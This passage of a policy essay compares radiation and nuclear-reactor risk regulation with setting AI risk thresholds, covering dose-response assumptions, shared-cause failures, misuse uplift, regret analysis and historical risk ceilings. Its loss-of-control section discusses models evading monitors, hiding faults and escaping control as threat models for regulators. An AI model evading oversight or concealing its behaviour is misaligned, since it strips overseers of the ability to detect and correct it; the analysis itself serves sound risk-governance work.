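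The method has changed engineers' minds. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reports that the 1975 study showed a small pipe break could matter more than the large break designers had prepared for. It also drew attention to human error. Four years later, equipment failures and human errors combined to damage a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

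The frequencies are harder to check. Recent assessments put the rate of core damage at American reactors between 4 in a million and 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. After the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, several researchers divided the number of past accidents worldwide by the total years of reactor operation, and got rates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. Siu and colleagues object that this treats all reactors as identical and unchanging. The American record, with one such accident in about 3,840 reactor-years, cannot show which estimates are right. If the true rate were 5 in 100,000, the middle of the recent assessments, the chance of at least one accident in that time would still be about 17 percent.

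### Failures that share a cause

The low probabilities in the event tree depend on the generators failing independently, but one flood or one bad fuel delivery can disable both. Suppose that a tenth of each generator's failures have a cause that also disables the other. The chance that both fail then rises from 0.04 percent to about 0.23 percent, and core damage becomes nearly six times as frequent. A third generator of the same kind would cut the risk by 98 percent if failures were independent, but by only 14 percent if the shared causes disable it too.

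At Fukushima, a tsunami flooded the backup power of three operating reactors, and critics complained that existing risk assessments had not predicted this. Siu and colleagues reply that an assessment ranks the accidents analysts can think of and cannot guarantee a complete list. That is a fair description, but it also means the estimated total risk is too low whenever the list omits an important accident.

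Software has the same weakness. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write the same missile-defence program many times, using 23 models and three programming languages. They then ran a million random inputs through the 48 versions that had passed a screening test. Two or more versions failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

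Taking a majority vote among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but the average would have fallen below one if the versions had failed independently.

AI risk models contain many such links. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that a model with 5 uncertain quantities has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and one with 10 has 45. Most current models assume these quantities are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified.

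### Fraud and harm to individual users

Fraud is the AI harm most like routine radiation. If AI deceives one extra person in 100,000 each year, hardly anyone will notice a change in their own risk, but a population of a billion will have 10,000 more victims a year. The harm adds up because deceiving one person barely changes the next person's risk. The curve is therefore roughly straight when harm is plotted against the number of people exposed, but not necessarily when it is plotted against capability. For example, an imitation of a relative's voice may fool almost nobody until it becomes convincing, and then fool many people.

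Adding up harms also involves a value judgement. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, recall a distinction drawn by Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis. On a scale that gives priority to individuals, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. A national total of fraud losses would hide whether a few people lost a lot or many people lost a little.

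Some users are much more vulnerable than others. A person in a mental health crisis, for example, may act on dangerous advice from a chatbot. The curve for such harms may be steep at low doses, and an average over all users would understate the danger to the most vulnerable. Radiation rules deal with this by setting lower limits for pregnant workers and minors.

These harms usually become visible sooner than radiation-induced cancers. Many fraud victims discover the loss within weeks, and banks can sometimes reverse the payment, although deaths are irreversible. Chance variation is also unlikely to hide an increase in such large populations. If a billion people already suffer a million frauds a year, chance typically moves the count by about 1,000, so 10,000 extra cases would stand out. But a 1 percent rise from unrelated causes would look the same, and there may be no similar group without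 AI to compare with.

### Misuse for mass harm

The harm from attacks intended to kill many people does not add up in this way, because a thousand failed attempts may do little damage and one success may kill thousands. The curve for a single attacker is also unlikely to be straight. Suppose an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, and AI raises the chance of success at each one.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all ten |
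|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

If AI steadily improves an attacker's chance of success at each step, almost no attacks succeed at first, and then successes increase rapidly. The curve has no true threshold, but a regulator who counted only successful attacks might think it did. A bottleneck, meaning a step that AI cannot help with, limits the success rate of the whole attack. If that step succeeds 1 percent of the time, the attack cannot succeed more often than that. A bottleneck in practical laboratory work would explain why AI helped novices far more with written biology problems than in the lab.

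Attackers differ in skill, so the curve for all of them together rises more gradually than the curve for any one attacker. When successes are rare, the expected number of successes is roughly proportional to the number of people who try. Restricting who can use a capable model may therefore reduce the risk even if the model does not change.

A company can cut off an attacker who uses its servers, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, spreads its risks irreversibly and across borders. Failed plots may provide a warning if investigators find them. Without that warning, people might notice an engineered epidemic only after it had spread.

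### Loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a definition of loss of control in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The definition therefore includes a tipping point after which people may no longer be able to shut a system down and correct it, although the outcome need not be extinction.

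Where that point lies depends on the gap between a model's ability to evade oversight and its overseers' ability to catch it. The same model could be controllable in one company and uncontrollable in another, so capability alone is a poor measure of the dose. Khlaaf and Myers West consider existential risks from AI speculative and object to AI companies using them to set society's risk thresholds. Without a precedent, nobody can calculate a credible frequency, but engineers can still trace how control might fail, as they did for reactor accidents before Three Mile Island.

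Reactor safety depends on *defence in depth*, several safeguards arranged so that one can fail without disaster. AI companies increasingly use AI to supervise AI, and those safeguards may fail for the same reason. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when similar models write, defend and test software, the defenders and testers tend to miss the flaws that the writer tends to create.

Near misses are the best source of early warning. The NRC rates events at reactors by how close they came to core damage. In the example with shared causes, if the power fails and the first generator doesn't start, the chance of core damage is about 1.2 percent, so regulators can learn from the event even if the second generator starts. Catching a model that has evaded a monitor provides similar information. But a capable model might hide a fault, which a broken generator cannot do, so an absence of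 near misses is less reassuring for AI.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The OECD and the UK AI Security Institute held a workshop on thresholds at the 2025 AI Action Summit, and their summary has a section headed "Beware the analogy". Some participants warned that AI systems are new, change constantly and serve many purposes. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, find that no other sector matches AI in all its key features, and they draw on four sectors.

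General-purpose systems pose a problem that the reply about novelty does not address. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that assessing a system's risks requires knowing the conditions in which it is meant to work. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a particular aircraft design and have no test for vehicles in general. Khlaaf also points out that hardware wears out at random, at rates engineers can measure, while software fails because of its design. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, add that modern AI does not divide into parts with separate failure rates. They compare assessing it to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic.

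Khlaaf's remedy is to specify the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, called an *operational design domain* in work on self-driving cars, and assess the system only within them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that organisations usually get AI agents approved by restricting what the agents can do until a conventional assessment fits. This suits an agent that schedules hospital appointments, but a criminal misusing a system will not stay within its approved uses.

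For misuse, it also helps to work backward from a harm to the capabilities it would require, because there are far fewer ways to start an epidemic than to use a chatbot. Wisakanto and colleagues do this, and they estimate likelihood in broad bands instead of exact probabilities. Khlaaf's objection is decisive against a claim that a model is safe in general, but much weaker against an analysis of one specific catastrophe.

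Intelligent adversaries create a different difficulty because, unlike failing equipment, they adapt to each fix. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that this adaptation quickly makes cybersecurity models obsolete. Nuclear regulators have not solved the problem either. In a 1989 ruling summarised in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, a court accepted the NRC's view that existing methods could not meaningfully measure the risk of sabotage.

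The NRC instead describes a hypothetical attacking force that plants must be able to repel, and tests their guards with mock attacks. Regulators treat some accidents similarly, requiring a plant to survive a specified failure however unlikely it is. AI companies can test safeguards the same way, against skilled people trying to misuse a model or against a model instructed to escape.

AI also helps defenders, for example by helping them fix software flaws, so total harm could fall before it rises as capability grows. This curve would look like hormesis, but regulators could count attacks and fixes separately. Jackson and colleagues describe a risk model that includes defences alongside attackers' capabilities. The balance between attack and defence will differ between fields, since a software fix may take days and a vaccine may take months.

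Radiation regulators can also compare an added dose with the natural background. AI has no such background, so the nearest substitute is the rates of fraud, hacking and epidemics without AI. Researchers need to record these rates soon. Jackson and colleagues warn that attacks made without AI will become harder to identify as people build AI into ordinary tools.

A millisievert does the same damage today as in 1956, but AI models and their uses change within months. Reactor assessments change too, but analysts had years for each revision. They developed detailed fire models after a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and later added accidents that begin while a reactor is shut down.

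Copies of a model can fail together, and this difference undermines simple addition more than any other. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an AI system with a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a year. If the failures are independent, about 10 hospitals will have one, and almost never more than 25. If a single fault affects every copy, there is a 99 percent chance that no hospital has a failure and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 do. The average is 10 in both cases, so a total like person-rem would be the same whether hospitals faced a few separate failures each year or a small chance of a national emergency.

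Reality probably lies between these extremes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education. Buying from several companies may help less than expected. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

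In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. Nobody has yet established whether this holds elsewhere, but if it does, greater capability would make individual failures rarer and shared ones more likely. One benefit of central control is that a company that discovers a fault can correct or withdraw every copy it hosts.

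Shared faults need their own class, even when each failure looks like an ordinary harm to a user. For the catastrophic classes, reactor safety offers ways to trace and block the paths to disaster, but its numerical frequencies do not apply to AI.

| Class of AI harm | Likely curve | Does it add up? | Can people undo it? | Does it show in time? | More fitting precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and harm to individual users | Roughly straight in the number exposed, steeper where a few are very vulnerable | Yes | Money sometimes, deaths never | Usually for fraud, less reliably for psychological harm | Routine low doses, with lower limits for sensitive groups |
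| One fault in many copies of a model | Little harm, then a jump | Only on average | Further harm often stops if the company can withdraw the model | Sometimes, through a smaller failure | Reactor accidents with a shared cause |
| Misuse for mass harm | Nearly flat, then steep | No, one success can dominate | No | Only if investigators find failed attempts | Reactor security, with tests against a specified attacker |
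| Loss of control | Unknown, with a tipping point | No | Only before the tipping point | Only if the model does not hide its behaviour | Reactor accidents, with layered defences and near-miss reports |

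## Choosing a working assumption where the data run out

Data on the harm from radiation run out below about 10 mSv, and data on AI cover much less of the dose-response curve. A regulator still has to assume something about the rest of the curve. When the NRC last made major changes to its rules, in 1991, it adopted the linear model as a policy choice because nobody had convincing evidence of a threshold for cancer.

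The choice of a working assumption need not be arbitrary. If regulators know how a harm comes about, they may have reason to favour one curve over another, even if nobody has measured the harm at low doses. If they don't know, they can still work out which mistaken assumption would have worse consequences.

### Adding to a process that already causes harm

People get cancer whether or not they encounter a particular carcinogen. *Fundamental carcinogenic processes* (Crump, Hoel and colleagues, 1976) showed that if a new carcinogen speeds up a process that is already causing cancers, the people exposed to it start partway up the dose-response curve.

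Let *D₀* be the background, expressed as a dose, *d* the dose of the new carcinogen and *β* its strength relative to the background. If *H* is the curve that relates the total dose to the risk, then for small *d*

*H(D₀ + βd) ≈ H(D₀) + β × H′(D₀) × d*

where *H′(D₀)* is the slope of the curve at the background dose. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so a small extra dose adds risk in proportion to its size, provided that the slope there is above zero.

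Suppose that harm rises with the square of the total dose. With no background dose, a dose of 1 causes 1 unit of harm and a dose of 2 causes 4, so doubling the dose quadruples the harm. On the same curve with a background dose of 100, an extra dose of 1 adds 201 units of harm and an extra dose of 2 adds 404, almost exactly twice as much.

Crump and colleagues also calculated how well the straight line holds in models where a cell becomes cancerous through several steps. If the extra dose raises the cancer rate by 10 percent, the true rate is at most 0.4 percent above the line. If it doubles the rate, the gap is at most 18 percent. The approximation fails when the background cancer rate is tiny. For a rare liver cancer caused by vinyl chloride, for example, an experimental dose might raise the rate by a hundred times the background. A line drawn from that point down to zero could overstate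 the risk of small doses up to 22-fold.

Even if each person has a threshold below which a dose is harmless, a small extra dose can still harm a few people if those thresholds vary widely, because some people are always just short of theirs.

Toxicologists disagree about how far to extend this reasoning. Burke, Dominici and colleagues (2009), in *Linear Low-Dose Extrapolation for Non-Cancer Responses*, defend a workshop's recommendation to stop presuming a threshold for diseases other than cancer. They want the choice of curve to take into account differences between people and their exposure to other chemicals. Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception*, accept the argument for chemicals that damage DNA, where a change in a single cell can grow into a tumour. They reject it as a general rule because most other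 diseases begin only when a disturbance overwhelms the body's ability to correct it. They also doubt that healthy populations contain many people on the verge of such a failure.

Both sides could be right about different diseases, so the argument has to be made for each disease separately. Even where it succeeds, it shows only that the curve is straight near the background, not how steep it is there. Rhomberg and colleagues otherwise criticise a National Research Council panel, but they agree with it that nobody can find that slope simply by drawing a line from high-dose data to zero.

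### When AI misuse fits the argument

For fraud, it is sensible to assume that a small increase in criminals' capabilities causes a roughly proportional increase in harm. Criminals already deceive people every day, and AI helps them do so more often or more convincingly. There are always some people who only just saw through the last attempt, and a slightly more convincing one could deceive them. Banks can absorb some extra attacks, but enough fraud already succeeds to show that their defences have gaps.

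The linear assumption is also sensible for attacks that require many steps, if people already carry them out occasionally. In the earlier example of a ten-step attack, raising the chance of success at each step from 50 to 51 percent increases successful attacks by 22 percent, close to the 20 percent expected from a straight line. But raising it to 70 percent multiplies them by 29, compared with 5 on the straight line. The linear assumption is therefore suitable for judging the next modest improvement in a model, but not for predicting the effects of a much stronger one.

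A result from Crump and colleagues' work on cancer can help with harms that have no precedent. They found that at small doses, risk is proportional to dose unless every route to cancer that the agent affects includes at least two events that happen only in its presence. Similarly, if a group can manage every step of an attack except one that only AI makes possible, its chance of success rises in proportion to the model's skill at that step. If two steps are impossible without AI, the chance rises with the square of that skill. A 1 percent chance at each step gives the group a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing both, while a 10 percent chance at each gives it 1 in 100.

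Threshold-setters should therefore find out how many steps of an attack the people they worry about could not complete without AI. The more such steps there are, the flatter the curve is at first and the faster it rises later. Loss of control is even further from the case Crump and colleagues described. AI systems have not been permanently escaping human control at some background rate that a new model could add to, so additivity gives no reason to expect a straight line.

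### A threshold in an unknown place

Suppose instead that there is a tipping point. Below it nothing happens, and beyond it a harm of size 1,000 strikes. All a regulator knows is that the tipping point is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100. At a dose of *d*, the chance of having passed it is *d*/100, so

*expected harm = 1,000 × d/100 = 10 × d*

Expected harm follows a straight line through zero, with no safe dose, even though every curve that might be true is a step. The line reflects the regulator's uncertainty rather than the harm itself. At a dose of 50, the expected harm is 500, but the actual harm will be either 0 or 1,000.

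Believing that a threshold exists is therefore not enough to justify treating low doses as safe. That also requires evidence about where the threshold is. If researchers could show that it lies above 10, the expected harm from doses up to 10 would be zero, and a regulator could allow them.

This reasoning works less well for radiation, because in the usual threshold model the cancer risk climbs gradually above the threshold instead of jumping. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 mSv, the expected risk at a dose *D* in that range is *a × D²/20*. That is half the linear estimate at 10 mSv and a twentieth of it at 1 mSv. When the threshold is uncertain, expected risk rises in a straight line if the harm is a sudden catastrophe, but along a curve that starts almost flat if the harm is gradual. For AI, the reasoning best supports the linear assumption where the harm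 would arrive all at once, as in a loss of control.

### What a safe step teaches

Each safe step is evidence about where the tipping point lies, but it can raise the estimated risk of the next step. Before anyone begins, the chance that the tipping point lies between 50 and 60 is 10 percent. Once people have reached 50 without harm, they know that it lies between 50 and 100. The next ten points are a fifth of that range, so the step to 60 now carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe.

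| Step | Chance of catastrophe, judged at the start | Chance, after reaching the step safely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 50 to 60 | 10% | 20% |
| 80 to 90 | 10% | 50% |
| 90 to 100 | 10% | 100% |

On these assumptions, a company is wrong to cite its safe record as a reason to take another step of the same size. The record shows that the present level is safe, but it also means that the next step is more dangerous.

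Both conclusions depend on harm showing promptly. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié study experiments that trigger a catastrophe whose effects appear only after a random delay, so it may be under way before anyone notices. Suppose that people have reached 50, and that a catastrophe, if triggered, would have had a 50% chance of becoming visible by now. If nothing has happened, there is a one in three chance that they have already passed the tipping point, and stopping does not remove that risk. If they wait until the chance of it becoming visible would have reached 90% and still see nothing, the risk falls to one in eleven. Liski and Salanié find that the best policy may be to stop experimenting and resume later. For AI, this favours a pause after a large jump in capability if the feared harm would take time to appear, as it would if a model were hiding its behaviour.

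The other condition is that the tipping point is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. If there is an even chance that no tipping point exists, the step from 50 to 60 carries a risk of 6.7 percent instead of 20. The risk also changes if the scale runs from 1 to 1,024 and the tipping point is equally likely to fall within any doubling. Going from 10 to 20 then carries a risk of 15 percent, and going from 50 to 60 only 6 percent, so steps of a fixed size become safer with experience.

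AI capability has no natural unit, so nobody can say which scale is right for it. A regulator who assumes the tipping point is equally likely at any amount of training compute will reach different conclusions from one who assumes it is equally likely to fall within any tenfold increase. It is best to calculate the risk of the next step under several assumptions, and to distrust any argument that holds under only one.

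Slowing development does not reduce risk unless researchers use the extra time to make models safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of hazard. *Step hazard* is the chance of crossing a tipping point, which depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. *State hazard* is the danger that accumulates each month while a model of a given capability is in use. Without that safety work, spreading the same advance over more months adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. In Gan's illustrative scenario, devoting all of a laboratory's computing power to safety research halves the hazard about every three months, but Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how productive such research is.

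### Comparing the costs of a mistake

If two curves remain plausible, a regulator can compare the consequences of wrongly assuming each one. Suppose strict rules cost 20 under either curve, while lax rules cost 100 if harm is linear and nothing if there is a threshold that exposures never reach. *Regret* is the cost of a choice minus the cost of the best choice in hindsight.

| | If harm is linear | If there is a threshold | Largest regret |
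|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of strict rules | 20 | 20 | |
| Cost of lax rules | 100 | 0 | |
| Regret after strict rules | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Regret after lax rules | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Let *q* be the probability that harm is linear. The expected loss is then 100 × *q* under lax rules and 20 under strict rules, so the break-even point is where *q* is 20 percent. A regulator who thinks the linear model is more than 20 percent likely should therefore choose strict rules, even if they think the model is probably wrong. Much of the debate over low-dose radiation is about which curve is best supported, but the answer matters for policy only if it moves the probability across the break-even point.

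Some regulators may feel unable to name a probability. They could instead use *minimax regret*, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Here it also favours strict rules, whose largest regret is 20, compared with 80 for lax rules. If an intermediate rule is possible and its losses change in proportion to its strictness, a rule four-fifths of the way from lax to strict lowers the largest regret slightly further, to 16.

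Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, but with two curves and costs of this kind, it always recommends the same option as giving each curve a 50 percent probability would. If strict rules cost 60 instead of 20, it would favour lax rules even if strong evidence put the probability of linear harm at 90 percent, which would make the average cost of lax rules 90. It is a useful check when experts' probabilities are little better than guesses, as they are for many AI harms, but a poor guide for radiation, because decades of research have made some curves more credible than others.

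A more cautious rule minimises the largest possible loss and ignores regret. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) applies this reasoning to a regulator who does not know what a developer will learn about a technology's dangers. A fixed tax on research and development up to a hard quota gives the best worst-case guarantee, and policies without that guarantee can do far worse. But worst-case reasoning has to exclude some possibilities. In Gan's scenario, a regulator can guarantee both a limit on monthly danger and a delay of no more than a year only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as assumed. If the research might be useless, no rule can guarantee both.

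### Irreversible and unbounded harm

The break-even probability falls as the worst outcome gets worse. If strict rules still cost 20, lax rules that could cost 10,000 are the worse choice when the chance of that outcome is above 0.2 percent. If lax rules could cost 1 million, the break-even probability is 0.002 percent, or 1 in 50,000. No trial or survey of experts can distinguish a probability that small from zero.

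In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed, using climate change as his main example, that expected losses can be infinite. If there is a 10 percent chance of losing 100, a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000, a 0.1 percent chance of losing 10,000, and so on without end, each possibility adds 10 to the expected loss. The total then has no limit, and almost any precaution would seem worthwhile. The economist William Nordhaus replied that this result depends on special assumptions about how fast the probabilities fall and how badly people would judge extreme losses. Weitzman accepted that capping the loss makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap, which nobody knows how to set.

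Such a calculation shows that the most extreme outcomes deserve attention out of proportion to their probability. But a regulator cannot choose a rule from it alone, because anyone can justify any rule by imagining a large enough catastrophe. Before giving an extreme outcome much weight, a regulator should ask for a specific account of how it would happen, with steps that other people can examine.

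Forgone benefits weaken the case for strict rules. If the rules also delay medical advances worth 40, the loss they cause rises from 20 to 60, and the break-even probability rises from 20 to 60 percent. This loss may also be irreversible, since a treatment that arrives two years late cannot help people who died waiting for it. A regulator who counts tiny chances of enormous harm must also count tiny chances of enormous benefit to be consistent.

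A temporary strict rule can be worthwhile even when a permanent one is not, if the harm is irreversible and the rule can be repealed. Suppose that the probability of linear harm is 10 percent, that a year of lax rules would be enough to cause the loss of 100, and that a year's research would reveal which curve is right. Suppose also that strict rules cost 4 for one year and 20 if permanent. Lax rules cost 10 on average, which is less than permanently strict rules. Imposing strict rules for a year, then repealing them if the research finds a threshold, costs only 5.6 on average. This remains cheaper than lax rules unless the probability of linear harm is below about 5 percent.

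This advantage disappears if no new evidence arrives during the year. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, which takes time, from learning by developing the technology further, which risks irreversible harm. It recommends limits on the speed of development that change as knowledge improves. It also notes that people have learned a great deal about the benefits and dangers of AI by building larger systems, and a complete halt would remove that source of knowledge. A temporary rule should therefore come with a plan for what researchers will study while it lasts.

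### Safety factors

For most harms other than cancer, toxicologists set limits without estimating the low-dose end of the curve. They find the highest dose that causes no observed harm in test animals and divide it by *safety factors*, also called uncertainty factors. The traditional factors are 10 for differences between animals and people and 10 for differences among people. If that dose is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day in rats, the acceptable dose for people is 50 / (10 × 10), or 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day.

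The method is simple and has worked tolerably for decades, but "no effect" often means only that the experiment was too small to find one. If none of 10 animals falls ill, the true rate could be as high as 26 percent, compared with 6 percent if none of 50 does. A smaller experiment is therefore more likely to find a dose that appears safe, and that dose tends to be higher.

Linear extrapolation creates a bad incentive of its own. Suppose that animals eat a diet containing 10 percent of some additive, and a large experiment shows that the extra cancer risk is below 1 percent. To keep the risk below 1 in 100 million, linear extrapolation would permit only 100 parts per billion, too little for a useful food additive. Even a perfect result would do almost nothing for the manufacturer, while evidence of harm would probably get the additive withdrawn. Crump and colleagues admitted that this gives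 industry a reason for the tests it sponsors "to be as bad as possible".

If regulators treated a trial without a significant result as proof of safety, AI companies would have an incentive to run small trials, which are less likely to detect a real effect. Even the largest laboratory trial with novices could not rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate. Regulators can reverse the incentive by comparing the upper end of the confidence interval with the threshold. A larger trial usually gives a narrower interval, which leaves the company more room below the threshold.

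An AI capability is harder to divide by ten than a dose is. A dose of zero means no exposure, so a tenth of a dose has a clear meaning, but a tenth of a score on a capability index does not. Training compute can be divided, but it is a crude measure. A regulator can instead create a similar safety margin by requiring safeguards when a model first helps people with an easier version of the dangerous task. The margin should reflect how much better skilled users do than trial participants and how much models are likely to improve before the next test.

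A safety margin also fails if the threshold is set too high. The ICRP now puts the threshold for cataracts at about 0.5 gray (50 rem, for gamma rays), while the American limit for the lens of the eye is 15 rem a year. In 2016 an American advisory council recommended lowering that limit to 5 rem. The NRC considers the evidence for the new threshold preliminary and notes that the annual limit is less than half of it. But a worker exposed at the limit would reach 50 rem in less than four years, so the margin protects people only if the damage does not accumulate.

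### When using AI may reduce total harm

The AI counterpart of hormesis is the claim that a more capable system lowers total harm because people use it for defence. This is more plausible than biological hormesis, at least in cybersecurity. It is also easier to test, because investigators can count attacks and fixes separately and the benefits could be large enough to measure within months.

A net benefit still does not justify every kind of release. Suppose that releasing a model to everyone would enable attacks causing 30 units of damage and help defenders prevent 50, for a net gain of 20. Giving it only to trusted defenders for the first six months might prevent 40 units and cause 5 through leaks, for a net gain of 35. Immediate general release would then be better than a ban but worse than starting with trusted defenders. The company should have to compare its plan with the best alternative,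 not just with releasing nothing.

The benefit must also reduce the harm in question. Better software security does not prevent an epidemic, and a faster vaccine programme helps only if the vaccine arrives in time. Gains and losses within one field may also fall on different people. A large bank might install every fix within hours, while a small hospital might take months and suffer most of the attacks. A regulator who credits AI with a net benefit should check that the most exposed group also benefits.

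### Precaution creates risks too

The *precautionary principle* holds, roughly, that people should guard against a serious possible harm without waiting for proof. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong versions are incoherent because every option, including the precaution itself, carries some risk, so a principle that forbids risky options forbids all of them. It seems to favor one option only because people notice one risk and overlook the others. For example, keeping a capable AI system off the market may prevent misuse but also delay a medicine or leave software flaws unfixed.

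The objection succeeds against the strong versions of the principle, but more modest ones can survive it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would limit the principle to cases where nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcomes are unacceptable, and people care relatively little about the gains they would give up. Daniel Steel, also a philosopher, requires consistency, which rules out any precaution that fails the test used to justify it. Sunstein, too, supports special precautions against catastrophes that are irreversible or whose probability nobody can estimate.

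Gardiner's last condition is the hardest to meet in the case of AI, because the possible gains in medicine and elsewhere are large. A short delay meets it more easily than a permanent ban, because people would still receive most of the benefits afterward.

The Mercatus Center's *Regulation under Uncertainty* objects to deliberate overestimates, arguing that the linear model exaggerates one risk and so leads regulators to accept larger ones elsewhere. If the evidence cannot decide between models, it recommends that regulators combine several, including a threshold or hormetic model. The paper is right that regulators should compare risks using their best estimates and add any extra caution openly afterwards, since a margin hidden in the estimate makes an honest comparison impossible.

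But combining models does not necessarily lower the estimate much. With the illustrative constants from earlier, the linear, threshold, hormetic and steep curves predict 10, 0, −2 and 26 extra cancers among 10,000 people who each receive 10 mSv. Their average is 8.5, close to the linear estimate. Without the steep curve, the average falls to 2.7. The result depends mostly on which curves are included and how much weight each gets, so regulators should explain those choices before anyone sees the result.

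In *How to Regulate Radiation Exposure*, Seel and Stein propose keeping the linear model but changing how regulators act on it, because any replacement would be just as hard to prove and might take years of litigation. American regulators also use a linear model for benzene, which causes leukaemia, but they set maximum concentrations based on an acceptable level of risk and do not try to eliminate exposure. Regulators can use a linear model to estimate the harm from a given exposure without being obliged to remove all of it.

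### Tiny risks multiplied by huge populations

Working assumptions are least reliable when someone multiplies a very small risk by a very large population, because the population makes the answer large without adding evidence about which model is right. Suppose each of the world's 8 billion people receives an extra 0.001 mSv, about a hundredth of the dose from a return flight between New York and London. The linear model predicts 800 cancers. With the same constants as before, the threshold model predicts none, the steep model 2,800, and the hormetic model 800 fewer than without the exposure.

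In 2007, the ICRP warned against using collective dose to add up very low doses over long periods, and in particular against using it to calculate cancer deaths from trivial individual doses. A 2021 ICRP publication still called collective dose a valuable tool for optimising protection. For example, if two ways of repairing a reactor expose similar workers to 10 and 20 person-rem, the first is usually better, even if nobody knows exactly how many cancers either would cause.

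Ignoring small doses altogether would take the warning too far, because it amounts to assuming a threshold. The case for scaling up a small risk depends on whether researchers have measured it at roughly the exposure in question. If careful trials and bank records confirmed the earlier figure of one extra fraud victim a year in every 100,000 people, scaling it up to a billion users would be sound, and investigators could check the total against reported cases.

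Suppose someone guesses that one user in 100 million will use the system to start an epidemic in the coming year. With a billion users, that would mean 10 epidemics, which is alarming but rests entirely on the guess. If the true rate were one in 100 billion, there would be one epidemic a century, and no trial of a few hundred people could distinguish between the two rates. A regulator would do better to estimate how many people have both the intention and the means to attempt such an attack, and how much the system would improve their chances.

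## Setting the ceiling: how much risk is too much

With a working assumption about the dose-response curve, a regulator can estimate how much harm a given exposure will cause. The regulator must still decide how much harm is too much, and data cannot settle that question. Several industries have set numerical limits on risk. The leading AI companies promise to keep severe risks low, but their safety frameworks do not state what probability of disaster they would accept.

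### Where existing ceilings came from

The American limit for radiation workers, 5 rem (50 mSv) a year, comes from a comparison with other jobs. In 1977 the ICRP used industries with a reputation for safety, where accidents killed no more than about 1 worker in 10,000 a year, as a benchmark for radiation work. At the time, it estimated the risk of fatal cancer at 1 percent per sievert, so a worker who received the full 50 mSv in a year faced a 1 in 2,000 risk from that dose, which is above the benchmark. But the ICRP expected the average worker to receive about a tenth of the limit, which meant a risk of about 1 in 20,000.

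When the ICRP raised its risk estimate fivefold in 1990, the average worker's risk became 1 in 4,000. This failed the test, although the level of risk considered tolerable had not changed. The ICRP lowered its recommended limit, but the NRC kept 5 rem in its 1991 rules, arguing that ALARA already held average doses far below the limit. The NRC's 2026 proposal would keep the limit but drop ALARA, the safeguard it had relied on to justify keeping the limit in 1991.

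Koessler and colleagues report that in Britain's nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between these thresholds, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In 1988, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explained its reasoning partly by comparison with everyday risks such as driving. About 5,000 people a year were then dying on British roads, or 1 in 11,000 of the population, so the upper threshold was close to a risk that most people took without much thought. Road deaths have since fallen to about 1,600 a year, or roughly 1 in 40,000, but the upper threshold is still 1 in 10,000.

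The NRC compared reactors with other causes of death. Under its 1986 safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death for an average person living within a mile of a plant. About 1 American in 2,000 died in an accident each year, so the goal was a risk of at most 1 in 2 million a year. A similar goal for cancer covered everyone within 50 miles in the 1983 version and within 10 miles in the final one. Using a wider area makes the same reactor look safer, because people who live far away would receive little radiation and so lower the average risk.

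Engineers derived aviation's ceiling of one in a billion per flight hour from the accident record. They took a rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to failures of the aircraft's systems, which gave a rate of one in 10 million. They then divided that rate by 100, the number of types of catastrophic failure they assumed each aircraft could have. The ceiling therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the whole flight. If the engineers had assumed 1,000 types, the ceiling would have been one in 10 billion.

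### How to justify a number

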